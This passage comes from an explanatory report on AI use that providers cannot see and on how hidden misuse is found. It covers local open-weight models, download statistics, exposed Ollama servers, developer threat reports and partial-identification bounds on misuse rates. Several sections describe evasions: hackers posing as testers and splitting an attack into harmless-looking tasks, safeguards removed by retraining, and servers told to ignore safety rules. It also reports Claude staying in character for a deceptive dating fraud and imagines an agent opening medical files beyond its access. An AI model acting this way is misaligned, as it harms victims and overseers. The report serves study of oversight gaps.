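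The insurer could also rent a machine from a cloud company and run vLLM on it. The cloud company would know who rented the machine and for how long, but it would have no request log because it wouldn't be answering the requests. Open-weight use therefore leaves no record when the model runs on a private machine, little when it runs on a rented one, and a fuller one when a hosting company runs it.

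### What the developer gives up

OpenAI can cut off an API customer whose requests keep looking dangerous, but it can't cut off someone who runs its open-weight gpt-oss models at home, because that person has no account to suspend.

Safeguards are also harder to improve. A provider can add a new safety classifier overnight and have it check every customer's next request. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it. Removing the old version from Hugging Face stops new downloads there but doesn't affect existing copies.

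Some developers ask people to accept conditions or give their details before downloading a model. The developer may then have a list of names, but anyone on it can pass the files on. Models with these requirements account for about 3.6% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

People can also remove a released model's safeguards through further training. The developer can examine an altered version only if someone publishes it or hands it over. Hugging Face learns a little about some private training because its training library, TRL, sends one anonymous message each time a training program starts. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* says the purpose is to learn which methods, model types and hardware people use. The message wouldn't show whether someone was training a model to write claim letters or to stop refusing requests.

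### Download counts

Researchers mostly measure open-weight use with Hugging Face's public download counts. But a program can add a download without fetching the model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for certain files, by default a small settings file, counts as a download, even if the request only asks for information about the file.

Suppose the insurer's programmers test their letter-writing software on 40 newly set-up machines a day, and each machine downloads the model again. Over a month, the tests add 1,200 downloads but produce no customer letters. The server that writes the customer letters downloaded the model once and may write 100,000 of them.

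Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to remove some of this noise. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Old models were still overcounted because automated software keeps downloading them. For example, vLLM's test system routinely downloads OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. For many of their results, the researchers therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

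That rule removes a lot of false use, but also the real use of old models. A company that still uses a model it chose two years ago is not counted.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main language models. Their total downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of these, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family, and American models accounted for 723 million.

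The sixfold rise probably overstates the growth in use, partly because automated testing grows along with the software industry. Lambert and Brand also removed unusual spikes only from the data up to July 2025, so some of the increase may come from spikes in later downloads that they left in.

Download counts can also understate use. Lambert and Brand point out that a cloud company may store one copy and serve it to many customers, and that people also download models from other sites, such as ModelScope. Even on Hugging Face, many people download a repackaged copy, so a developer who looks only at its own page will miss those downloads. In Longpre and colleagues' data, three groups that convert models into convenient formats accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads.

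Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers organisations on paid plans daily totals for their own pages, and sells the largest customers a log of individual requests. Each entry shows the country, region, software and a scrambled version of the user's identity or internet address. The log would let a developer distinguish 1,200 test downloads from downloads by 1,200 people, but it wouldn't show what any of them did with the model.

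### Derivatives, surveys and hardware sales

Another common measure is the number of derivatives, which are models made by adapting an existing one. Publishers on Hugging Face can tag the model they started from. By February 2026, Qwen was the starting point for 69% of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's data. Adapting a model takes effort, so a derivative is better evidence of interest than a download. But derivative counts show what people build on, not how much they use it, and many people never publish the models they adapt. The insurer's letter-writing model, trained on confidential files, would not be counted. The counts also include spam, which Lambert and Brand say explains most of a jump in June 2024.

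Surveys could reach people whose use no server records, but they measure rare behaviour imprecisely. If 1% of adults run local models, a random survey of 2,000 would find about 20 of them, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.4%. Surveys would also undercount, because some people wouldn't know that an app on their phone contains a local model, and people who run one to hide something are unlikely to mention it.

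Hardware sales are even weaker evidence, because the graphics cards that run models also run games, and a laptop bought for office work can run a small model. Sales of large servers could at most give a rough upper limit on private use of the largest models, and only if someone knew how many of those servers did other work.

### How much use is open-weight?

The best-known estimate of the open-weight share comes from OpenRouter's traffic, which includes only hosted use. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models' share of its tokens had grown to about a third by late 2025, and judged that it had settled at roughly 30%.

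The 30% figure could be too high or too low. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because it favours models that have no API elsewhere. Customers who want Claude or GPT models can buy directly from the developers, so 30% is probably too high for hosted traffic as a whole. Longpre and colleagues also cite research that puts closed models at 80% of usage, which would leave 20% for open-weight ones.

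Mozilla.ai, which makes tools for open-weight models, raises the opposite objection. OpenRouter's study reported that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share. Mozilla.ai's *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* replies that these models are designed for ordinary computers and often run on them, so OpenRouter doesn't record that use. Mozilla.ai has a commercial interest in this argument because it offers a platform that tracks local use, but the point is sound. Models under 10 billion parameters make up about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, although some of those downloads may come from automated tests, which also favour small models.

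If h is the open-weight share of hosted tokens, and L is the number of local tokens divided by the number of hosted ones, then

open-weight share of all tokens = (h + L) / (1 + L)

If usage studies miss 30% of hosted use (h), they would miss 33% of all use if local use were 5% as large as hosted use, and 53% if it were half as large. Nobody has measured the ratio of local to hosted use (L).

A rough calculation suggests that people chatting with models on their own laptops add little to total token use. If ten million people each used 100,000 tokens a day, enough for more than 160 simple questions, they would use one trillion tokens a day. Fireworks processes over 40 times as many. Mozilla.ai may well be right that OpenRouter's data miss a lot of people and a lot of useful work, but these people probably account for few tokens. Company servers and local agents could add far more, but there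 isn't even a good guess at how much.

### Scans of exposed servers

Researchers can observe some private machines directly by searching for those whose owners have left them open to outside requests. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting lets it accept requests from other machines, including any on the internet if nothing else blocks them.

*Silent Brothers* describes the largest published search of this kind. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, ran it with Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices. Over 293 days, they repeatedly looked for computers that answered as Ollama servers and recorded which models and abilities each one listed. They found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% of them were in China.

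Most of these hosts appeared only briefly. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them exactly once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. If the scanners identified hosts by internet address, as is usual, they may also have counted a home computer several times as its address changed.

The scan shows quite a lot about how people set up their machines:

- Nearly half of the hosts could call tools, so they may have been able to run code or reach other software.
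- About 22% could read images.
- 72% of the model copies used 4-bit quantisation, which suggests that most owners were making do with ordinary hardware.
- At least 201 hosts used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS could read only some hosts' instructions, so the true number is higher.

SentinelLABS doesn't report what people asked these models, so a host that can call tools might be managing a company's database or turning on someone's lights. The researchers couldn't classify the network for 16–19% of hosts, depending on the method.

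The most common model families on exposed servers were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order. This ranking is a useful check on the other measures, which Lambert and Brand describe as strongly correlated. Their data agree on large trends, such as the rise of Chinese models, but much less on single families. Meta's Llama was second in total downloads and first on exposed servers, but from August 2025 it had no share of the open-weight tokens in their OpenRouter data, which cover the ten most used open models each month. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had 27% of those tokens in January 2026 but comparatively few downloads. Customers of a routing service can switch models by changing a line of code, while people with a working model on their own disk seem to leave it there. Old versions and their faults probably survive longest on machines that the developer can't reach.

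Other scans give very different totals. In *Ollama Drama*, Censys counted 10,600 exposed servers that it was confident about. About 1,500 of them answered at least one of two test questions. NewMaxx (2026) reports that the security company Cyera estimated roughly 300,000 in May 2026. These numbers alone don't show growth, because a count at one moment, a total over 293 days and an estimate measure different things.

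Cyera made its estimate when it disclosed a flaw that let outsiders read an exposed server's memory, including other users' conversations. The fix had been available since February, but the release notes didn't describe it as a security update, so many owners didn't know they needed it. Until they installed it, outsiders could read conversations that the model's developer could not see.

Exposed servers are a poor sample of local use. Their owners changed a setting, either to reach the model from elsewhere or by mistake, and the scan is most likely to find machines that are always on. Tools are therefore probably more common on these servers than on a typical laptop. The scan also covers only Ollama, and the owner may not be the person using the machine. SentinelLABS warns that criminals can run spam or phishing through an open server while the owner pays for the electricity.

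### Ordinary use and the case for concern

Most local use is probably mundane. Mozilla.ai's examples are translation, summaries and processing private data, which is roughly what the insurer does with its letters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes more striking uses. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone. Privacy aside, they need a local model because a hosted service would not work in a field without a signal.

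A person who expects a provider to block or report them has a strong reason to run a model that no provider monitors. But this is little reason to suspect any given local user. Suppose, as before, that one user in 100,000 is planning something seriously harmful, and that such people are 50 times as likely as others to run models locally. About one local user in 2,000 would then be dangerous. That person is still a concern, because no provider's classifier will block their requests and no account history will connect one request to the next.

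How much this unseen use matters depends on what the models can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's September report gives an average gap of about four months, with a similar lag in the length of tasks that models can complete.

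The gap is wider in the area where misuse worries developers most. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, open-weight models will have the cyber abilities that closed models had in June 2026, when Anthropic began to require 30 days of retention, by around the end of 2026. Monitoring by providers would then have given defenders a useful but temporary lead of about half a year to prepare.

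These figures describe the best open-weight models, which few people can run at home. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has a trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits each it needs about 500 GB of memory. The most common models on the exposed servers had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and models that small are much further behind. Someone who wants nearly the best abilities without a provider watching has to buy expensive hardware or rent it, and if they rent, the cloud company has their name and a billing record.

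## How hidden misuse and failures come to light

People discover some of the misuse and failures that usage studies miss. A developer may trace hackers through accounts on its service, or a hotline may receive images that someone made with a model on a home computer. Each route tends to reveal particular kinds of cases, and hardly any show how common those cases are.

### What developers catch on their own systems

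In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It believes the group works for the Chinese state. A handful of the attacks succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage.

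The hackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic caught them because the activity went on for so long. It could then follow the attack closely enough to see that Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work. Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the campaign ran unnoticed. The hackers also appear to have passed some of their access to other teams, whose work Anthropic couldn't follow because its records cover only the use of Claude.

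Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents a larger collection of cases, from operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes the operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic attributes to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company. The group took students' personal data from an education company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Thirteen of its agents gathered documents on a schedule, whether or not anyone was at a keyboard.

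Anthropic doesn't say when this operation began or what first drew its attention. It knows a surprising amount about the operators, probably because it could read their text. Under a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract, it probably wouldn't have had most of that evidence.

Fraud can be even harder to recognise from the text. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to write about 2.36 million messages from more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps. At least 25,000 users received them, at most about 94 each on average. The studio advertised the service as fully human and paid real people to make video calls, so that suspicious users would believe the messages also came from real people.

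The deception didn't show in any single exchange, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. A usage study that included this traffic would probably have counted it as role-play. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character in its reply. Anthropic says it often stops accounts like these through its general checks for account abuse, since most of them belonged to known reseller networks.

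One case shows how ZDR can hide misuse from a developer. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a ZDR service to hide their content. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the scientists could still reach Claude through companies with ZDR. The platform also began using a competitor's model for prompts that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic couldn't see those prompts.

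Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in rival states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search could not have covered most of what the platform's users sent under zero data retention (ZDR).

A developer's reports cover only people it caught misusing its own models and chose to write about. Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they aren't typical. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Ten published cases could therefore be most of what it found or a tiny part.

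Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, and in that case a laboratory copied Claude's abilities. Anthropic credits these models' safeguards for their absence from the hacking cases. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that the people who misuse these models are better at hiding it. The 30-day rule for these models makes that explanation somewhat less likely.

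### Tips, victims and security firms

A developer sometimes finds misuse only because an outsider noticed the result. Anthropic removed an account used to write pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The station broadcast the material daily on FM, so thousands of people may have heard it, but listeners could not tell that a model had drafted it. The investigators knew who was behind the station, and Anthropic used its records to connect those people to Claude.

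Similarly, two companies described parts of one Russian espionage operation. In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on how hackers were stealing data from hotel guests. Two months later Anthropic linked that method to a group that had used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Anthropic could also describe how the group built and repaired its tools. Outsiders have better reason to believe the two accounts because they fit together than they would have to believe a report from Anthropic alone.

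Victims can notice a problem very quickly when the damage is visible, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke in. In August 2025, attackers put malware into Nx, a popular set of programming tools. The malware stole login details with the help of AI coding assistants that some victims had already installed. The stolen data appeared on public pages, users reported the problem, and the malicious versions were gone in about five hours. It's less clear how much the AI assistants contributed to the theft.

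Stolen API keys can stay in use for weeks. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys and broke into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals used a company's stolen key for about three weeks. The keys' owners could in principle have noticed the extra use on their bills, but the hacktivist's requests were mixed with their own, and a company that runs many agents may be used to large swings in its bill.

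Victims report what they notice, and they often can't tell that AI was involved. If hackers break into an insurance company, its logs may show unusual logins and copied files. But unless the hackers leave their prompts behind, the logs may not show whether a person or an AI agent chose each step, or which model the agent used. The insurer would then report an ordinary break-in, and nobody would count it as misuse of AI.

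### Malware that calls a model

Malware that calls a model can provide better evidence of AI use, because the prompts may be inside the program. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described a program called LameHug that arrived in emails to government bodies and stole documents. While it ran, it sent requests to a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model hosted through Hugging Face. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence.

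CERT-UA learned of the emails on 10 July and published its findings a week later. Anyone who examined the program could see which model it used and the instructions it sent, but not the model's answers on each victim's computer or the number of victims. Any log of the requests would have been held by the company hosting the model, not by Alibaba, which developed it.

Other samples stay unnoticed for much longer. In September 2025, SentinelLABS described a program called MalTerminal that used OpenAI's GPT-4. It relied on an interface that OpenAI retired in November 2023, so somebody must have written it before then. SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack, and it may have been an experiment or a demonstration.

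This uncertainty caused a false alarm in August 2025. The security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). The program used one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models through Ollama, so OpenAI had no log of its requests. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype. ESET had correctly described what the program could do, but couldn't tell from the sample alone whether criminals were using it.

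This route also misses most ways of using AI to write malware. If a criminal has a local model write a program that never calls a model itself, the program may look much like one a person wrote. Analysts can then only guess from its style, which is weak evidence now that so much ordinary software is also AI-written.

### Abuse images that reach a hotline

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. Its figures are probably the best public evidence about the use of open-weight models to make such material. *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, including 3,443 videos, compared with 13 videos the year before.

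In the first half of 2026, the latest period with figures, the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). These figures exclude videos, so they aren't comparable with the total of 8,029.

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) have seen child sexual abuse offenders on dark web forums warn one another against cloud-based models, because a company might keep the data and trace it to a person. Some forums ban users who try such services. The IWF calls models that run on the offender's own machine "the tool of choice". A developer's threat report could therefore show very little of this abuse even if there were a great deal.

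The IWF also sees some of the altered models. In December 2025 its analysts examined one forum that offered 202 of them, including models that produce likenesses of identified abuse victims and child actors. This is rare direct evidence of what people do to open-weight models in private, and it exists only because the makers chose to share their work. The IWF believes that it cannot see a substantial part of the material, which is kept on offline devices or shared in encrypted exchanges.

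The IWF probably undercounts AI-generated images even in the material it receives. Its researchers label an image as AI-generated if it contains an obvious mistake, if the victim says it is fake, or if its creator has provided information about how AI was used, according to Euronews' *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (2026). As models improve, fewer AI-generated images will contain obvious mistakes, so more could be counted as photographs. Some analysts already recognise some images as synthetic only because they know the child and know that the event never took place.

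AI-generated material is growing but is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) handles. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) cites 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193. The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* counts 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, so about one in 630 contained such imagery.

Children's own reports are a partial check on this trend. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may not have involved AI, but the reports come from the children pictured, and the two counts rose together.

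A hotline knows when it received an image but usually not when the image was made, so nobody can calculate the typical delay between the two. Details in the file sometimes identify the model or software used, but often no such details remain. An image that its maker never shares doesn't reach a hotline unless the police find it on a seized computer.

### Courts and insiders

Court cases can reveal failures that no single victim could prove. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested to him that no person had read his application. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over.

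Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the ruling didn't decide whether it does. The company told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools in the period concerned. Each applicant knew only their own result. A lawsuit can force a company to produce records that someone could use to compare results for different groups of applicants, but in this case that became possible only years after the first rejections.

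Regulators can demand such records without waiting for an applicant to sue. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest's lending model used the loan default rates of applicants' colleges, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company hadn't properly tested for this. Scoring software like Earnest's and Workday's may work quite differently from a language model, but applicants refused by a language model know no more about how the decision was made.

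People inside an organisation can expose a failure much sooner. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of a program that the US government's cost-cutting team had used to flag Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation. A source had given ProPublica the program's code and the list of flagged contracts. The program's model had valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

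The program's author had joined the department only in March, so the delay was under three months. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the list, but it wasn't clear how much the model's errors had contributed to the cancellations, because the department said that staff reviewed those decisions. A model provider would have had little chance of spotting the problem, because taking extracts from contracts and returning valuations in the requested format is an ordinary office task.

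Insiders can also reveal failures that a company knows about but has not disclosed, as OpenAI employees did when they told Reuters about the German wiki. But insiders have to understand that something is wrong, have evidence, and be willing to risk their jobs. They seem more likely to come forward about a government programme or a famous AI company than about the insurer's claims software.

Delays across these routes range from about five hours for Nx to several years for Workday. Discovery took longer where each person saw only one decision than where the damage appeared in public. Anyone who relies on a provider's logs may therefore find that the evidence has been deleted. A 30-day log still holds it when victims complain within a week, but the relevant entries would have been gone for years by the time Mobley went to court.

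### Which route would reveal what

The table shows the most that each route is likely to reveal about six kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Developer's report | Victim or security firm | Malware sample | Hotline | Court or insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Hosted models only, often through links between accounts | The loss, but often not the AI | Only if the fraud uses malware | Rarely | After an arrest or lawsuit |
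| Cyberattack | Hosted models only | The break-in, but often not the AI | Yes, if the malware calls a model | No | After an arrest |
| Abusive imagery | Hosted models only, which many offenders avoid | Yes, if the person in the image learns of it | No | Yes, if someone shares or reports it | After police seize a device |
| Agent exceeding its authority in a private network | Only if the text shows it and the provider still has the text | The deployer, if something breaks | No | No | An employee who reads the logs |
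| Biased or wrong decisions in hiring or credit | Unlikely, since each decision looks ordinary | Rarely, since an applicant sees one refusal | No | No | Yes, but often after years |
| Misbehaviour of a privately altered model | No | Only if the output does visible damage | Only if malware calls it | Only if it makes abusive imagery that circulates | An employee, or a seized device |

The problems in the first three rows, fraud, break-ins and abuse images, can each come to light through several partial routes, because they affect people who may complain or leave something that outsiders can find. Discovering the problems in the last three rows mostly depends on someone inside the organisation, who may have no reason to look and may not be free to publish what they find.

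A lender's model could refuse 54% of 5,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 50% of 5,000 equally creditworthy applicants from another. It would then refuse 2,700 people in the first group, 200 more than at the second group's rate. None of the 2,700 can tell whether they are among the extra 200, so they have little reason to complain, and the pattern is visible only in the lender's records.

An agent can also exceed its authority without causing harm that anyone would notice. Suppose someone gives the insurer's agent too much access, and it opens employees' medical files while looking for duplicate claims. It changes nothing, and its list of duplicates is correct. The insurer's logs record that the agent opened the files, but they also record millions of permitted actions. The employees don't know their files were opened, so they don't complain.

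Hidden misuse sometimes comes to light because a third party has records of it. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI had been forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, some of which contained sensitive information. The customers got useful answers and may never have suspected anything. Anthropic noticed because the requests reached its servers. It would have had no record of them if Moonshot had sent them to a different model running on Moonshot's own servers.

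A privately altered model usually has no such third party. Suppose the insurer retrains its letter-writing model on old letters from its most cost-conscious office, and the model starts to leave out the paragraph on how to appeal. Some policyholders give up claims they would have won. Each of them has only one letter, with nothing to compare it to, and the only log is on the insurer's server. An employee could find the problem in an afternoon by comparing 200 letters from before the change with 200 from after it, but the insurer hasn't asked anyone to do that.

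## What can be inferred from the part that is seen

Suppose a provider studies its consumer chats and finds misuse in one conversation out of a thousand. It is tempting to conclude that people rarely misuse AI, but that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The sample could have included misuse.
2. The study recognised most of the misuse in its sample.
3. Use outside the sampling frame has about the same rate of misuse, or a lower one.
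4. A low rate means that there is little misuse to worry about.

The first premise can fail when a study leaves out flagged conversations, as Anthropic's did in September 2025.

The second is doubtful for skilled offenders, who can split their work into harmless-looking requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose openly malicious requests ChatGPT refused. The developer instead got innocuous pieces of code from it and probably assembled them elsewhere. If a classifier recognises half of all misuse and raises no false alarms, the measured rate will be 0.1% when the true rate is 0.2%. False alarms raise the measured rate.

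The fourth premise rests on confusing a rate with an amount. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, so one in a million is still 2,500 a day, and one of them might do more harm than all the others.

The third premise is the hardest to defend, because the logs contain no evidence for it.

### Bounds on the overall rate

Let s be the share of all use that the study could have sampled. Then

overall rate = s × observed rate + (1 − s) × unobserved rate

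Suppose s, the share of use that is seen, is 40%, and the observed misuse rate of 0.1% is correct. The overall rate is then 0.04% if none of the unseen 60% is misuse, and 60.04% if all of it is. The logs are consistent with both figures and anything in between.

Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range rather than a single number. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, shows that without any assumption about the missing cases, the range is exactly as wide as the missing share, here 60 percentage points. A larger sample wouldn't narrow the range, but covering a larger share of use would. If s were 90%, the range would be 0.09% to 10.09%.

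The logs can't rule out that every unseen request is misuse, though nobody believes this. Setting a lower upper bound on misuse therefore requires an assumption that doesn't come from the logs.

| Assumption about unseen use | Overall rate of misuse |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04% to 60.04% |
| At least as much misuse as in seen use | 0.1% to 60.04% |
| At most ten times the seen rate | 0.04% to 0.64% |
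| No more misuse than in seen use | 0.04% to 0.1% |
| The same rate as in seen use | 0.1% |

The drop from 60.04% to 0.64% comes entirely from the assumption of "at most ten times". If the right limit is twenty, the upper bound is 1.24%. A researcher who reports 0.64% should therefore explain why ten is a reasonable limit.

People who treat a rate from a usage study as the rate for AI in general are making the assumption in the last row, usually without noticing. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski thinks it is rarely credible in observational studies, and it seems especially weak here because people choose their channel partly according to who can watch them. He also describes a general trade-off in which stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible answers.

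Epidemiologists had much the same problem early in the Covid pandemic. By 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test, so without further assumptions the infection rate could have been almost anything. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. This was credible because people generally needed symptoms or close contact with a case to get a test. After allowing for false negatives, they put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%, which is still a wide range but excludes nearly half of the possibilities.

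With AI misuse, many people would assume the opposite, that offenders hide and misuse is therefore more common in the unseen group. This assumption raises the lower bound but leaves the upper bound at 60.04% (second row of the table), because it doesn't limit how common misuse could be in that group.

Comparing providers could narrow the range, but only by assuming that their true misuse rates are the same. Suppose a second provider's study covers 95% of its use and finds a misuse rate of 0.3%. Its overall rate must lie between about 0.29% and 5.29%, and under that assumption the first provider's rate must too. But the rates would differ if offenders prefer whichever provider keeps fewer records, as they may.

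### When misusers move out of sight

Suppose a million people use a hosted chatbot and 1,000 of them misuse it, a rate of 0.1%. The provider starts banning accounts, and 500 of the misusers switch to open-weight models on their own machines and continue the misuse there. The observed rate halves to 0.05%, but there are still 1,000 misusers. If 400 of those 500 had given up and only 100 had switched, total misuse would have fallen by 40%, but the provider's logs would look the same.

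OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes what looks like a case of displacement, the criminologists' term for offenders moving elsewhere when they are blocked. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found out only because of this second request. The user's reports also mentioned locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models, though it isn't clear whether the campaign against Takaichi used them. The campaign seems to have reached very few people, but nobody can tell whether ChatGPT's help would have changed that.

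Deepfake pornography provides more systematic evidence. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other sites. They used activity in each site's other pornographic sections to estimate the deepfake activity expected without these events. Actual deepfake activity rose above the estimate on all three sites.

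On one of the sites the rise began before the House vote, so something else may explain part of it. We also can't tell from growth on three sites how much of MrDeepfakes' activity moved and how much stopped. But *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar shift in the models themselves, with about 5,000 deepfake models moving to Hugging Face after Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned deepfakes of real people.

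Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situations where it happens. Crime was usually not displaced, and when it was, the displacement was on average smaller than the project's gains. Sometimes crime also decreased outside the targeted area.

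It is hard to say how well this carries over to AI. Switching to a locally run model is probably easier than finding another street to burgle, since someone with a suitable laptop can download one in an evening. But many people won't bother. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

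Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds this difference into a mathematical model of whether a developer should release a model's parameters. Sophisticated attackers who can't get the model look for a substitute, and the chance that they have found one by time t is

1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which they find substitutes. Commey sets λ at 0.95 a year as a baseline, which is an illustrative value and not a measurement. At that rate, 61% of them have a substitute within a year. Opportunists, who misuse a model mainly because it is easy, usually have far less access to substitutes.

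The same reasoning applies to bans. If the 500 people who leave the chatbot are 50 sophisticated attackers and 450 opportunists with no alternative, about 31 of them will be active again after a year. The total number of misusers will have fallen by 47%, close to the 50% fall in the logs. But the 31 missing from the logs are among the most capable, and they could do much of the harm.

### Whether hidden use is worse

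Some evidence suggests that criminals now prefer models that nobody monitors. The security company Flashpoint (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 criminals had the skill and software to run customised or jailbroken models on their own infrastructure. ReliaQuest, another security company, reports that some users of criminal forums move to uncensored open-weight models, but others jailbreak commercial models or buy discounted accounts for them. Both companies sell protection against such threats, so they have little reason to play them down.

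Some misuse that looks hidden passes through a provider. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relies on jailbroken commercial APIs. For models that people run themselves, there is no observed rate of misuse to start from.

Other hidden channels are probably safer than consumer chat. An insurance company, for example, can find out which clerk sent a request and can fire anyone who misuses the tool. Its app does little except summarise claims and draft replies, and its overnight agent gets the same instruction each time. Requests like these make up a lot of business traffic, and few people would choose an employer's monitored system to plan a crime. This is still an argument rather than a finding, because Anthropic's separate figures for consumer and business use don't show how often people misuse Claude.

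Both views can be right at once. Suppose the unseen 60% of use consists of 55% business traffic with a misuse rate of 0.01% and 5% private use of open-weight models with a rate of 1%. The overall rate is then

0.4 × 0.1% + 0.55 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.096%

This average is slightly below the 0.1% in the logs, so the usage study would have estimated it almost exactly. But more than half of all misuse would be in the private channel, which has a twentieth of the use. The safe business traffic would offset that channel's higher misuse rate in the average, but it would not reduce the harm to victims.

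### What zero cases can show

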